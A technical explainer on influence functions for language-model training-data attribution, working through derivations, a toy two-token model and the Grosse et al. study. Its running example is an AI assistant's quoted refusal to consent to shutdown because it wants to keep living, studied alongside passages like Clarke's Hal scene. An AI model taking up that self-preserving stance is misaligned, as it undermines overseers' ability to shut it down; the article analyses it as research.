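# Response functions and the counterfactual meaning of influence scores for language-model training data

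## Training data, log-probability and the question an influence score answers

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, which training repeatedly adjusts to make the documents in a large corpus more probable. Training data attribution looks for the training documents that influenced a particular behaviour of the trained model. One method, influence functions, comes from robust statistics. It gives each document an influence score, which estimates how much a chosen measurement of the model would change per unit of extra weight on that document in training. The measurement is usually the log-probability of a text that somebody wants to explain.

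### The shutdown query

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, computed such scores for four language models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. In one text they wanted to explain, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The reply is a refusal, on the grounds that the assistant enjoys living and learning and wants to carry on for as long as possible. The prompt and the reply (the "completion") together make up the query.

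The researchers scored at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each from the pretraining corpus, the general text a model trains on before further training makes it an assistant. For the largest model, the highest-scoring passage is a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. The ship's computer, Hal, counts down to an engine burn and asks why the crew cannot stay, while a crew member with a hand near the cutoff switch wonders whether Hal is lonely. The second passage has no computer in it and describes a man dying of thirst in a desert and watching a snake. The rest of the top ten includes canned replies for a chatbot about its emotions, a story about a household assistant that freezes its owner's bank cards, and an anecdote about a truck bought with a worthless voucher.

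According to the estimate, a little more weight on the Clarke passage would raise the log-probability of this exact reply more than the same added weight on any other passage searched. The ranking does not show that the model picked up its dislike of shutdown from Clarke. *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work, describes the same thing as the effect of adding one more copy of a document to the dataset.

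The reply came from an assistant that had been fine-tuned (trained further to shape how it responds), but the scores describe smaller models that had only been pretrained. The analysis therefore concerns how a reply like this entered the model's initial repertoire, as Grosse and colleagues point out, and leaves open why the finished assistant gave it rather than another. A score also doesn't explain why a passage was influential. In a talk about the work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, the speaker notes that Hal is not resisting shutdown in this scene, only expressing humanlike motives such as loneliness. Human readers see a "survival instinct" in Hal, the man in the desert and the reply, which is a plausible interpretation but not a result of the calculation.

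### What goes into the number

Take a document $z$ with tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$. The model, with parameters $\theta$, gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The document's loss is minus the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities:

$$L(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\theta)$$

Suppose a model gives the first token of a two-token text a probability of 0.5 and the second token, given the first, a probability of 0.1. The text then has probability 0.05, log-probability about −3.0 and loss about 3.0. These values use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. A rise of 1 nat in log-probability multiplies the probability by $e$, about 2.7, and a rise of 0.1 nats multiplies it by about 1.105.

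Training tries to make the average loss over all $N$ documents small:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta)$$

Up-weighting a document $z_m$ means adding $\varepsilon L(z_m,\theta)$ to this objective. Every document already has weight $1/N$, so $\varepsilon = 1/N$ adds one copy and $\varepsilon = -1/N$ removes one. For the shutdown query, the measured quantity $f(\theta)$ is the log-probability of the reply given the prompt.

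The rest is calculus. The gradient of a function, written $\nabla f$, lists how fast the function changes as each parameter moves, so that for a small move $\delta$

$$f(\theta+\delta) \approx f(\theta) + \nabla f(\theta)^\top \delta .$$

The Hessian, $H = \nabla^2 J$, lists how fast the gradient of the training loss itself changes as the parameters move:

$$\nabla J(\theta+\delta) \approx \nabla J(\theta) + H\delta .$$

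The curvature of the loss around its minimum determines how far a small push from one document moves the parameters. They barely move where the loss curves steeply, because the other documents immediately counteract the push, but they move a long way where it is nearly flat.

Now let $g(\varepsilon)$ be the log-probability of the reply after somebody has minimised the altered objective from scratch. Nobody can afford to compute this curve for millions of documents, so influence functions replace it by its tangent line at zero:

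$$g(\varepsilon) \approx g(0) + g'(0)\,\varepsilon, \qquad g'(0) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m).$$

The slope $g'(0)$ is the influence score. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the document's gradient, which the inverse Hessian converts into a change in the parameters. The gradient of $f$ then converts that change into a change in $f$, measured in nats.

A positive score means that extra weight on the document raises the log-probability of the reply and that less weight lowers it. A negative score means the reverse. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the same convention. If the training document were the query itself, with only the reply counting towards the loss, more training on it should make the reply more probable, so the score should be positive. In that case $\nabla L = -\nabla f$ and the score is $\nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla f$, which is positive whenever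 the curvature is positive in every direction.

Papers use different sign conventions for influence scores. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) measures the query's loss instead of its log-probability, and considers removing the document instead of adding weight to it. These two reversals cancel, so a document that supports the query still gets a positive score. Koh and Liang (2017), who brought influence functions to deep learning, also measure loss but add weight to the document, so a supporting document gets a negative score. To interpret a score's sign, a reader needs to know both which quantity was measured and whether the document gained or lost weight.

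### More weight, retraining, and where the model learned it

Somebody looking at the Hal ranking might want to know what would change if training gave the passage slightly more weight, which is the question the formula addresses. They might instead want to know what would change without the passage. Answering that requires a second training run, and the answer depends on how Anthropic retrains the model. Or they might want to know where the model learned to talk like this in the original training run.

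These can differ even in simple cases. If the corpus held 200 near-identical copies of the Hal scene and no other text about lonely computers, retraining without one copy would change almost nothing, since 199 would remain. Giving one copy a little extra weight might not do much either. Yet it would be fair to say the model learned about lonely computers from those 200 copies.

Text the model never trained on can also have a high influence score. Grosse and colleagues wrote sentences for their experiment, after the model was trained, about Zorald Pfaff, the fictional first president of the Republic of Astrobia. Some of these sentences had a clear positive influence on a query about the same president. The formula accepts any text, whether or not it was in the training corpus, and estimates the effect of adding weight to it now, so a high score doesn't show that the model learned from that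 text.

Researchers easily switch between these questions. Sindlinger and colleagues first describe influence functions as a way to find which examples are "responsible for a model's output", then as an estimate of what would happen if one retrained without an example, and finally, when they give the formula, as the effect of an infinitesimal reduction in weight. Their experiment is more careful than their wording. They train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any document that shows a chosen grammatical pattern or fact, check that only the first model has learned it, and then test whether high scores identify the removed documents. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, keep the questions separate. They interpret a score as the response of a model's grammatical preferences to up-weighting a sentence, not as a direct prediction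 of retraining without that sentence, and run separate retraining experiments to measure the effect of removal.

The distinction matters even when the answers are exact. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a logistic regression that sorts small images of clothing, a model that has exactly one best setting of its parameters and is simple enough for accurate calculation. The paper ranked training images by the exact effect of removing each one, and again by the exact effect of giving each one a specific amount of extra weight. The rankings diverged as the amount of weight changed, because the two procedures measure different things and not because of estimation error.

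Researchers can also study the effect of stories like Clarke's without influence scores, by varying the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on corpora with varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI led to a notable increase in misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. This makes it more plausible that fiction about computers affects how a model talks about itself. But the result concerns the effect of many documents on a general tendency, so it can't show whether the influence score of a single passage is right.

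### From a score to a prediction

What most readers want from a score is a prediction. Stated per extra copy, the inference runs: this document has score $s$, so training on one more copy of it would raise the log-probability of the query's completion by $s$ nats. To get there, and from there to a claim about how the model behaves, one has to assume that:

1. The training objective has a single best setting of the parameters, and training reached it.
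2. One extra copy is a small enough change in weight for the tangent line to stay close to the true curve.
3. Finding the best parameters again for the altered objective gives the same result as an actual training run on the altered corpus.
4. The computed curvature is accurate.
5. The log-probability of the completion captures the behaviour of interest.

The assumption that training reached a single optimum is false for large language models. Many settings of the parameters can fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss has settled at any of them. The formula also leaves out the order in which a training run reads its documents and the random numbers it starts from. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits, which are groups of parameters that come to work together during training. The full Hessian,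 which describes the curvature of the loss, would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries for a model with 52 billion parameters, so they used a compressed approximation, and only for the parameters in one type of layer.

Experiments are needed to measure how much error each failure causes. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared influence estimates with actual retraining on networks small enough to retrain, and split the disagreement into five parts. Most of it came from where the retraining starts, from a term that practitioners add to make the Hessian invertible, and from training that had stopped early. The tangent line and the approximate linear algebra contributed much less, by at least a factor of ten in most of the networks. They concluded that the estimates were fairly accurate, but for a different question from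 the one people had been asking. This is encouraging about the arithmetic, though their networks were far smaller than 52 billion parameters, but it is little help to someone who wants to know what retraining would do.

The assumption about log-probability could fail even if every calculation were exact. A model can refuse to be shut down in thousands of different wordings, and the score concerns only one of them. For the 810-million-parameter model, the highest-scoring passages for the shutdown query include a history of Anglican clergy after the American Revolution and a report on a coalition crisis in Israel. They share only a few words with the reply, such as "continue existing". Giving these passages more weight in training may well make that exact reply more probable, but it's hard to believe that it would make the model more likely to resist shutdown in general.

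Grosse and colleagues translated the query into Korean and Turkish. The ten English passages that had scored highest for the original query had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but a good deal in the largest, which has 52 billion parameters. Shared English wording cannot explain that influence, so the largest model's scores seem to reflect something closer to the meaning of the reply.

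Measuring the behaviour directly would be even better, but the formula needs a gradient, and a yes-or-no outcome such as "refused" or "agreed" doesn't have a usable one. Researchers therefore have to choose a smooth quantity to use instead. To study whether a model prefers grammatical sentences, Dai and colleagues built theirs from the difference in log-probability between a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The choice affects the results. Li and colleagues got a significantly different ranking of the training data when they replaced the query's loss with the classifier's raw output score for the image and changed nothing else.

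## The response function and its slope

The log-probability curve $g(\varepsilon)$, whose slope at zero is the influence score, depends on $\varepsilon$ only through the response function. For a document $z_m$, this function takes a weight $\varepsilon$ and returns the parameters that minimise the altered training loss:

$$\theta^\star(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\,\big[\,J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z_m,\theta)\,\big]$$

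At $\varepsilon = 0$ this gives $\theta^\star$, the best parameters for the original corpus. At $\varepsilon = 1/N$ it gives the best parameters for a corpus with one more copy of $z_m$. The weights then add up to slightly more than one, but dividing the objective by $1+\varepsilon$ turns it back into an average without changing which parameters minimize it. In these terms, $g(\varepsilon) = f(\theta^\star(\varepsilon))$.

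Bae and colleagues subtract $\varepsilon L$ in their response function instead of adding it, because they start by asking what happens when an example is removed. Their slope therefore has the opposite sign.

Computing the slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ takes no retraining, because it depends only on derivatives at the parameters one already has.

### Deriving the slope

At the minimum of a smooth function the gradient is zero. So for every $\varepsilon$ close to zero,

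$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star(\varepsilon)) = 0 .$$

This is the stationarity condition. At $\theta^\star(\varepsilon)$, the gradient from the corpus as a whole cancels the gradient from the extra weight, which favours parameters that make $z_m$ more probable.

The left-hand side is zero for every small $\varepsilon$, so its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ must be zero too. The weight appears once as an explicit factor and twice more inside $\theta^\star(\varepsilon)$. Differentiating all three gives

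$$\big[\nabla^2 J(\theta^\star(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z_m,\theta^\star(\varepsilon))\big]\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star(\varepsilon)) = 0 .$$

Now set $\varepsilon = 0$. The term with the document's own second derivatives drops out, $\nabla^2 J$ becomes the Hessian $H$ at the trained parameters, and what remains is a system of linear equations for the slope:

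$$H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derive the same result slightly differently. They write the new parameters as $\theta^\star + \Delta$, expand the stationarity condition to first order in $\Delta$, solve for $\Delta$ and keep only the terms proportional to $\varepsilon$. This is like replacing the training loss near $\theta^\star$ with a bowl of the same curvature. The extra weight tilts the bowl, and the parameters jump to its new lowest point, a move known in optimisation as a Newton step.

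### What the derivation assumes

The definition requires the altered loss to have a unique minimiser. If several parameter settings minimise the loss equally well, there is no single curve to differentiate. Bae and colleagues ensure uniqueness by assuming strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, everywhere. The loss of a neural network isn't strongly convex, which is one reason they later replace this response function with a different one.

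The derivation also needs the gradient of the training loss to be zero at the parameters where one computes the slope, because that is the stationarity condition at $\varepsilon = 0$. To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose that training stopped early, at parameters where $\nabla J$ is not yet zero. Koh and Liang's expansion then gives

$$\Delta \approx -\big[H + \varepsilon\nabla^2 L(z_m)\big]^{-1}\big[\nabla J + \varepsilon\nabla L(z_m)\big].$$

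Even with $\varepsilon = 0$, this is a move of $-H^{-1}\nabla J$, which is the effect of training for longer and has nothing to do with the document. At a true minimum this move is zero, so all of $\Delta$ comes from the extra weight.

Solving for the slope requires an invertible Hessian. If the loss is completely flat in some direction, the equations for the slope have no unique finite solution. A unique minimum does not guarantee an invertible Hessian. The function $J(\theta) = \theta^4$ has a unique minimum at zero, but its second derivative there is also zero. Adding a document with loss $\theta$ and weight $\varepsilon$ moves the minimum to $-(\varepsilon/4)^{1/3}$. A weight of 0.001 moves it by 0.063, or 63 times the weight, and a weight of 0.000001 moves it by 6,300 times the weight. The response function exists and is continuous, but its slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ is infinite.

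Koh and Liang call their assumption strict convexity, which $\theta^4$ satisfies. But their proof uses the stronger condition they state next to it, a positive definite Hessian, which means positive curvature in every direction at the minimum. If that condition holds and the loss is smooth, the Implicit Function Theorem guarantees that the stationarity condition defines a smooth curve of parameters near $\varepsilon = 0$, so differentiating it is legitimate.

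### From parameters to a log-probability

The slope of $\theta^\star(\varepsilon)$ is a list of numbers, one per parameter, and nobody can read anything off a list with billions of entries. So Grosse and colleagues apply the chain rule to $f(\theta) = \log p(z_c \mid z_p;\theta)$, where $z_p$ is the prompt and $z_c$ the completion, and arrive at the formula for the score:

$$g'(0) = \nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

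It helps to split this up by direction. A Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions $q_1, q_2, \dots$ (its eigenvectors) with curvatures $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, such that a push along one of them moves the parameters only along that direction. In these terms the score is a sum:

$$g'(0) = -\sum_j \frac{(\nabla f \cdot q_j)\,(\nabla L \cdot q_j)}{\lambda_j}$$

A direction contributes to the score only if the document pushes the parameters along it and the reply is sensitive to that change. Other things equal, a direction with curvature 0.01 contributes a hundred times as much as one with curvature 1.

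**The document's gradient**, $\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$, depends on how badly the trained model predicts the document. Koh and Liang show this for logistic regression with two classes, where the gradient contains the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. An example that the model classifies confidently and correctly has almost no gradient, while outliers can have a lot of influence. Similarly, if a language model has memorised a passage and gives every token a probability close to 1, the passage's gradient is close to zero. Its influence score will then usually be small for any query, even if the model learned the relevant fact from that passage, unless the loss is extremely flat in the directions that matter.

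The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. To test its effect, they left it out of the formula for a logistic regression that classifies handwritten 1s and 7s. For a test image of a 7, every training image of a 7 then appeared to help and every 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values are never negative, so any two images have a non-negative dot product and only the labels decide the sign. With the inverse Hessian restored, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful. They were so different from the test image, as measured by the model, that training on them made the model less confident that the test image was a 7. The correction for curvature can therefore reverse a score's sign as well as change its size.

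**The query's gradient**, $\nabla f(\theta^\star)$, shows which parameter changes affect the probability of this reply. It is a sum over the completion's tokens only, with the prompt as context. A document can change the parameters a lot and still score zero if the change is in directions that don't affect the reply's probability.

The formula also lets Grosse and colleagues multiply the query's gradient by the (approximate) inverse Hessian only once per query. Each document then requires one gradient and one dot product.

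### A model with one parameter

All of this can be checked by hand on a very small language model. It has a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and a corpus of 100 documents with one token each, 10 of them A and 90 of them B. There is no context to take into account, so the model has a single parameter, a logit $\theta$, which sets the probability of A to $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The average loss is

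$$J(\theta) = -0.1\log p - 0.9\log(1-p).$$

The derivative of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, so the gradient of the average loss is $p - 0.1$. This gradient is zero at $p = 0.1$, so the best model gives A a probability equal to its frequency in the corpus. The corresponding logit is $\theta^\star = \log(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.197$.

Let the query be the token A with no prompt, so that $f(\theta) = \log p$, and let $z_m$ be one of the A documents. At the optimum:

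- the document's loss is $-\log p$, with gradient $-(1-p) = -0.9$;
- the Hessian is the derivative of $p - 0.1$, which is $p(1-p) = 0.09$;
- the query's gradient is $1-p = 0.9$.

The score is therefore

$$g'(0) = -\,0.9 \times \frac{1}{0.09} \times (-0.9) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.09} = 9 .$$

In this model one can also compute the response function itself. With extra weight $\varepsilon$ on an A document, the stationarity condition is $(p - 0.1) - \varepsilon(1-p) = 0$, and solving it for $p$ gives

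$$p(\varepsilon) = \frac{0.1+\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

So $g(\varepsilon) = \log(0.1+\varepsilon) - \log(1+\varepsilon)$, and its slope at zero is $1/0.1 - 1 = 9$, which matches the formula. The first term is 10 because A makes up only a tenth of the corpus, so adding an A document increases the count of A by a proportion ten times as large as the document's weight. The second term is subtracted because the added document also makes the corpus bigger, which slightly reduces that gain.

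The toy model satisfies every assumption of the derivation: it has one minimum, training reached it, and the curvature there is 0.09. These assumptions can easily fail. Real language models have a separate logit for each token, and adding the same number to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the toy model had two logits instead of one, it would have a line of equally good minima and a Hessian with no inverse, even though each minimum would still give $p = 0.1$ and the curve $g$ would be unchanged.

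Each B document has loss $-\log(1-p)$, with gradient $p = 0.1$, so its score for the query A is $-0.9 \times 0.1/0.09 = -1$. The ten scores of 9 and ninety scores of −1 add up to zero. This happens at any exact minimum, because the gradients of all the training documents cancel there and each score is the same fixed linear function of the document's gradient. Giving every document the same extra weight doesn't change which parameters are best, so the total effect has to be zero. A positive score thus means that more of this document, relative to the rest of the corpus, would make the reply more probable.

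### Adding a copy and removing one

A score of 9 is a rate per unit of weight, and one copy among 100 documents has a weight of 0.01. The tangent line therefore predicts that one more A document raises $\log p(A)$ by 0.09 nats, and the exact change can be found by counting documents.

| Change to the corpus | Weight $\varepsilon$ | New $p(A)$ | Tangent line | Exact change in $\log p(A)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
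| Add one A document | 0.01 | 11/101 ≈ 0.1089 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| Remove one A document | −0.01 | 9/99 ≈ 0.0909 | −0.090 | −0.095 |
| Add one B document | 0.01 | 10/101 ≈ 0.0990 | −0.010 | −0.010 |

The tangent line passes through zero, so reversing the sign of $\varepsilon$ reverses the sign of the estimate, whatever the model or the data. The estimated effects of adding and removing an A document are therefore equal and opposite. Grosse and colleagues rely on this when they call the adding and removing formulations equivalent. The equivalence holds only for the estimates, since in this example the true effect of removal is about 12% larger in magnitude than that of addition.

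The true effects differ because the curve bends. The next term in the expansion of $g$ shows by how much:

$$g(\varepsilon) - g(0) \approx 9\,\varepsilon - \tfrac{99}{2}\,\varepsilon^2$$

The squared term has the same sign whether $\varepsilon$ is positive or negative. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 or −0.01, it lowers the answer by about 0.005, from 0.090 to 0.085 or from −0.090 to −0.095.

The slope falls from 10.1 with nine A documents in the corpus to 9 with ten and 8.1 with eleven. As A becomes more common, the model gives it a higher probability, so one more example adds less. The tangent line uses the slope at ten for both removing and adding a document, although removing one moves along the steeper part of the curve and adding one moves along the flatter part. The resulting error is about 5% here, and it grows when the token is rarer or when many documents change weight together.

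### Slopes and deletions in statistics

Statisticians studied both the slope and the effect of deletion long before anyone applied them to neural networks, at first for different reasons.

The slope comes from robust statistics, the study of how badly a few wrong observations can distort an estimate. Hampel (1974) studied it in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describing it in the abstract as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". The ordinary average is the simplest case. It minimises the squared loss $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, which has curvature 1 and gradient $\theta - z$, so the formula gives a slope of $z$ minus the average. An observation ten times as far from the average has ten times the influence, with no upper limit, so one typing error can ruin the average. Hampel also discusses the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values and which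 statisticians sometimes prefer for this reason.

The idea of measuring a data point's influence by deleting it comes from regression. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) examined how far the fitted coefficients move when one data point is left out. One example relates American employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962. Leaving out 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, moved the coefficients most. The year 1956 had the largest residual (the gap between the data and the fit) after adjusting for its expected size, but leaving it out would have moved the coefficients much less.

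Checking every point might seem to need a new regression each time, but linear regression has an exact shortcut. If $X$ is the table of explanatory variables, $x_i$ its row for point $i$ and $r_i$ that point's residual, then removing the point changes the coefficients $\hat\beta$ by

$$\hat\beta_{(-i)} - \hat\beta = -\,\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-v_i}, \qquad v_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i .$$

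The number $v_i$, which statisticians call leverage, lies between 0 and 1 and is high for points with unusual explanatory variables. Applying the influence formula to the same regression with $\varepsilon = -1/N$ gives only the numerator. So in linear regression the tangent line always gives the correct direction of the change but underestimates its size by a factor of $1 - v_i$. This error is small for a typical point in a large dataset, but for a point with a leverage of 0.95, the tangent line captures only a twentieth of the effect of removal.

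*Assessment of Local Influence* (Cook, 1986) plots the whole curve between full weight and deletion by varying a data point's weight continuously. It compares two points whose deletion would shift the fit by the same amount. The curvatures Cook gives correspond to leverages of 0.95 and 0.01, so the tangent line at full weight recovers 5% of the effect of deletion for the first point and 99% for the second. The two points would therefore tie in a ranking by deletion but be far apart in a ranking by slope. Cook concluded that deletion is a good way to look for gross errors but misses how sensitive an analysis is to small changes in weight.

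Koh and Liang ask how deleting a training example would change a machine-learning model, but they estimate the change from the slope, using a formula from Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). Earlier statistical work had mostly used small datasets, in one case with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, with a penalty on large parameter values that guarantees a single minimum with positive curvature. For the 500 images with the largest scores, the predicted effects of removal closely matched the results of retraining. With that many images and such a penalty, a single image has little leverage, so the slope closely approximates the effect of deleting it.

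## Reading a score as a change in log-probability

In the two-token model, multiplying the A document's score of 9 by the weight of one copy turned it into a predicted gain of 0.09 nats. Doing the same for any score, which means dividing the slope by the number of documents, gives a scaled score:

$$s = \frac{g'(0)}{N}, \qquad \frac{\text{new probability}}{\text{old probability}} \approx e^{s}.$$

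A scaled score of 1 therefore predicts that one added copy multiplies the completion's probability by $e$. In a pretraining corpus, $N$ is many millions, so a reader needs to know whether a published score already includes the division by $N$.

### Looking for the factor of 1/N

Grosse and colleagues are slightly unclear about whether their score includes the factor $1/N$. Their formula for the score omits it, and they multiply by the weight of one copy afterwards. But when they explain the size of their results, they treat a score of 1 as the effect of adding one copy, which is correct only if they have already divided by $N$. They do write out the factor in an appendix on the influence of individual tokens.

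The sizes of the values also suggest scaled scores. In one query the model continues the Gettysburg Address, and the highest-scoring passage, which contains the speech, scores 0.452. Suppose the model only counted, like the two-token model, and $k$ of the $N$ documents contained the speech. The unscaled score would then be $N/k - 1$ and the scaled score about $1/k$. A scaled score of 0.452 would mean that about two documents contained the speech, while an unscaled score of 0.452 would mean that 69% of the corpus did. A language model does far more than count, so the estimate of two is unreliable, but the two readings differ by a factor of more than ten million, and only the scaled one is plausible.

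Other papers include the division in the definition of the score. In *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) give each training example a weight inside the average loss, normally 1. Raising that weight from 1 to 2 adds one copy of the example, so the A document's score in their units is 0.09.

### Sums, averages and length

Grosse and colleagues sum a document's loss over its tokens because their method of estimating the curvature depends on summing. Many implementations use the average instead. If every document has the same length, as Grosse and colleagues' 512-token passages do, averaging does not change an exact score, because it divides both the document's gradient and the Hessian by 512, and the two factors cancel.

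Summing and averaging the loss over tokens give different scores when documents differ in length. Averaging every document's loss gives each token of a short document more weight in training than each token of a long one, which changes the training objective. Averaging only the gradient of the document being scored, without changing the Hessian, makes the score an effect per token. A 12-token document would then score 20 times as high as a 240-token document with the same total effect.

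The completion's log-probability is also a sum over its tokens. The shutdown refusal has 58 words, so a score of 0.1 means an average rise of less than 0.002 nats per word, too small to notice at any one word. For a two-word completion such as "George Washington", the same score would mean an average rise of 0.05 nats per word. This makes scores for different queries hard to compare. The top score for the Gettysburg continuation (47 words) is 50 times the top score for the second half of Tolstoy's sentence about happy and unhappy families (9 words). Length accounts for a factor of about 5, and the remaining factor of about 10 needs another explanation.

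### How large the scores were

For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues scanned over 5 million passages and plotted the 500 highest scores for each of eight queries. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none exceeded 1.

The highest scores roughly follow a power law, meaning the share of passages scoring above $x$ falls as a fixed power of $x$, so very high scores are much more common than under a bell curve. For the shutdown query, the fitted exponent is 2.28. In the paper's formula, this is the exponent for the share above $x$, but the paper also says that the fitted distribution has an infinite standard deviation, which is true only if that share falls with an exponent of 1.28. If the exponent is 1.28, about 41% of the passages above any high threshold also exceed twice that threshold.

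In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this a very crude measure because it ignores negative scores. If many passages raise or lower the log-probability roughly at random, counting only the increases inflates the total and understates the importance of the top passages.

Scores were higher in the smallest model. The table gives the scores of passages that the paper prints for both models. These are not always the highest scores, partly because the researchers left out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens.

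| Completion | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comic account of Canada's prime minister | 2.570 (probability × 13) | 0.096 (× 1.10) |
| Plan for making paperclips | 0.910 (× 2.5) | 0.075 (× 1.08) |
| Refusal to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | 0.681 (× 2.0) | 0.126 (× 1.13) |
| "the Consumer Price Index" | 0.122 (× 1.13) | 0.055 (× 1.06) |

The passage with a score of 2.570 is a post about remixing a song by Nickelback, a band the comic account mentions. The passage with a score of 0.910 is just the word "paper" repeated. One possible reason for the difference is that a larger model predicts both the passages and the completions better, so it has smaller gradients, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

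### Did the model learn these completions from many documents?

The completions carry much more than 1 nat of information, but no single passage in the plots adds as much as 1 nat. Grosse and colleagues write that the model therefore appears to have learned the completions from many training examples collectively, rather than from one or a handful.

One weakness is that the scan covered only part of the corpus, and with a power-law tail the largest score keeps growing as the search widens. For the shutdown query, the fitted tail implies that the highest score in a corpus ten times the size of the sample would be about six times the sample's highest, or 2.7 times if the exponent is used as written in the paper's formula. Extrapolating a fitted tail is risky, but a few scores above 1 elsewhere in the corpus would not be surprising.

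A score also measures what one more copy would add at the end of training, which can be much less than the earlier copies added. Replacing nine of the ten A documents in the two-token model with B documents lowers $\log p(A)$ by 2.3 nats, but the scores predict a fall of only 0.9. Small scores at the end of training therefore don't show that each document's contribution was always small.

The Tolstoy query is a useful test because the model has plainly memorised the sentence. The highest-scoring passage quotes the sentence in full, but its score is only 0.009, which predicts a rise in probability of less than 1%. All of the top 100 passages contain near-identical text. The model's output could well depend on many documents here too, but those documents would be copies of one sentence, which is the sort of memorisation one might have hoped to rule out for the assistant's replies.

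There is better evidence about those replies than the size of the scores. Grosse and colleagues also searched passages selected for sharing words with the query, a method biased towards finding near-copies. They found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence, apart from famous quotations and passages that targeted memorisation. This makes simple copying unlikely, but it doesn't show how many documents the model needed.

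### Why scores are not shares of credit

It is tempting to add up the scores and give each document a percentage of the behaviour. This fails because, as in the two-token model, the scores add up to zero at an exact minimum of the training loss with no penalty on the parameters:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L(z_i,\theta^\star)\right]=0 .$$

The bracket is the gradient of the training loss, which is zero there. Replacing $H^{-1}$ with any other matrix, such as one from a poor approximation to the curvature, therefore doesn't change the total.

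Shares of credit, unlike these scores, should add up to the total change in log-probability during training. If the two-token model started with a probability of 0.5 for each token and training reduced $p(A)$ to 0.1, the log-probability of A fell by 1.61 nats, so the shares should add up to −1.61. A document can also have a negative score without containing anything opposed to the query. A B document has a negative score because the probabilities of A and B must add up to one.

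With a penalty $R(\theta)$ on large parameter values, the documents' gradients together cancel the penalty's gradient instead of cancelling each other. The scores then add up to $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla R$, the predicted effect of weakening the penalty, because adding weight to every document reduces the penalty's relative weight. If training stopped early, the total also includes the predicted effect of finishing it. Real scores therefore need not add up to exactly zero, but their total is still not the log-probability the model gained from its data.

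Shapley values, which come from game theory, do divide a total among the documents. They average the effect of adding a document over many subsets of the corpus. Measuring that effect directly requires training a model on each subset, which is infeasible for large language models.

### Documents the model already predicts well

The gradient of a memorised passage is close to zero because each token's gradient shrinks as the model's probability for that token, $p$, approaches 1. The gradient of $-\log p$ with respect to the correct token's logit is $-(1-p)$, and with respect to any other token's logit it is that other token's probability. These other probabilities add up to $1-p$, so the whole gradient shrinks in proportion to $1-p$. A token with $p = 0.999$ has roughly 1/500 of the gradient of a token with $p = 0.5$.

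The inverse Hessian can make up for some of this, because the loss is also flatter where the model is confident. In the two-token model the curvature is $p(1-p)$, and a document identical to the query has an unscaled score of

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p},$$

which is 9 at $p = 0.1$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. The flatness cancels one factor of $1-p$, but the query's own gradient supplies another. In practice, the term that researchers add to make the Hessian invertible, known as damping, also limits how much the flatness can compensate.

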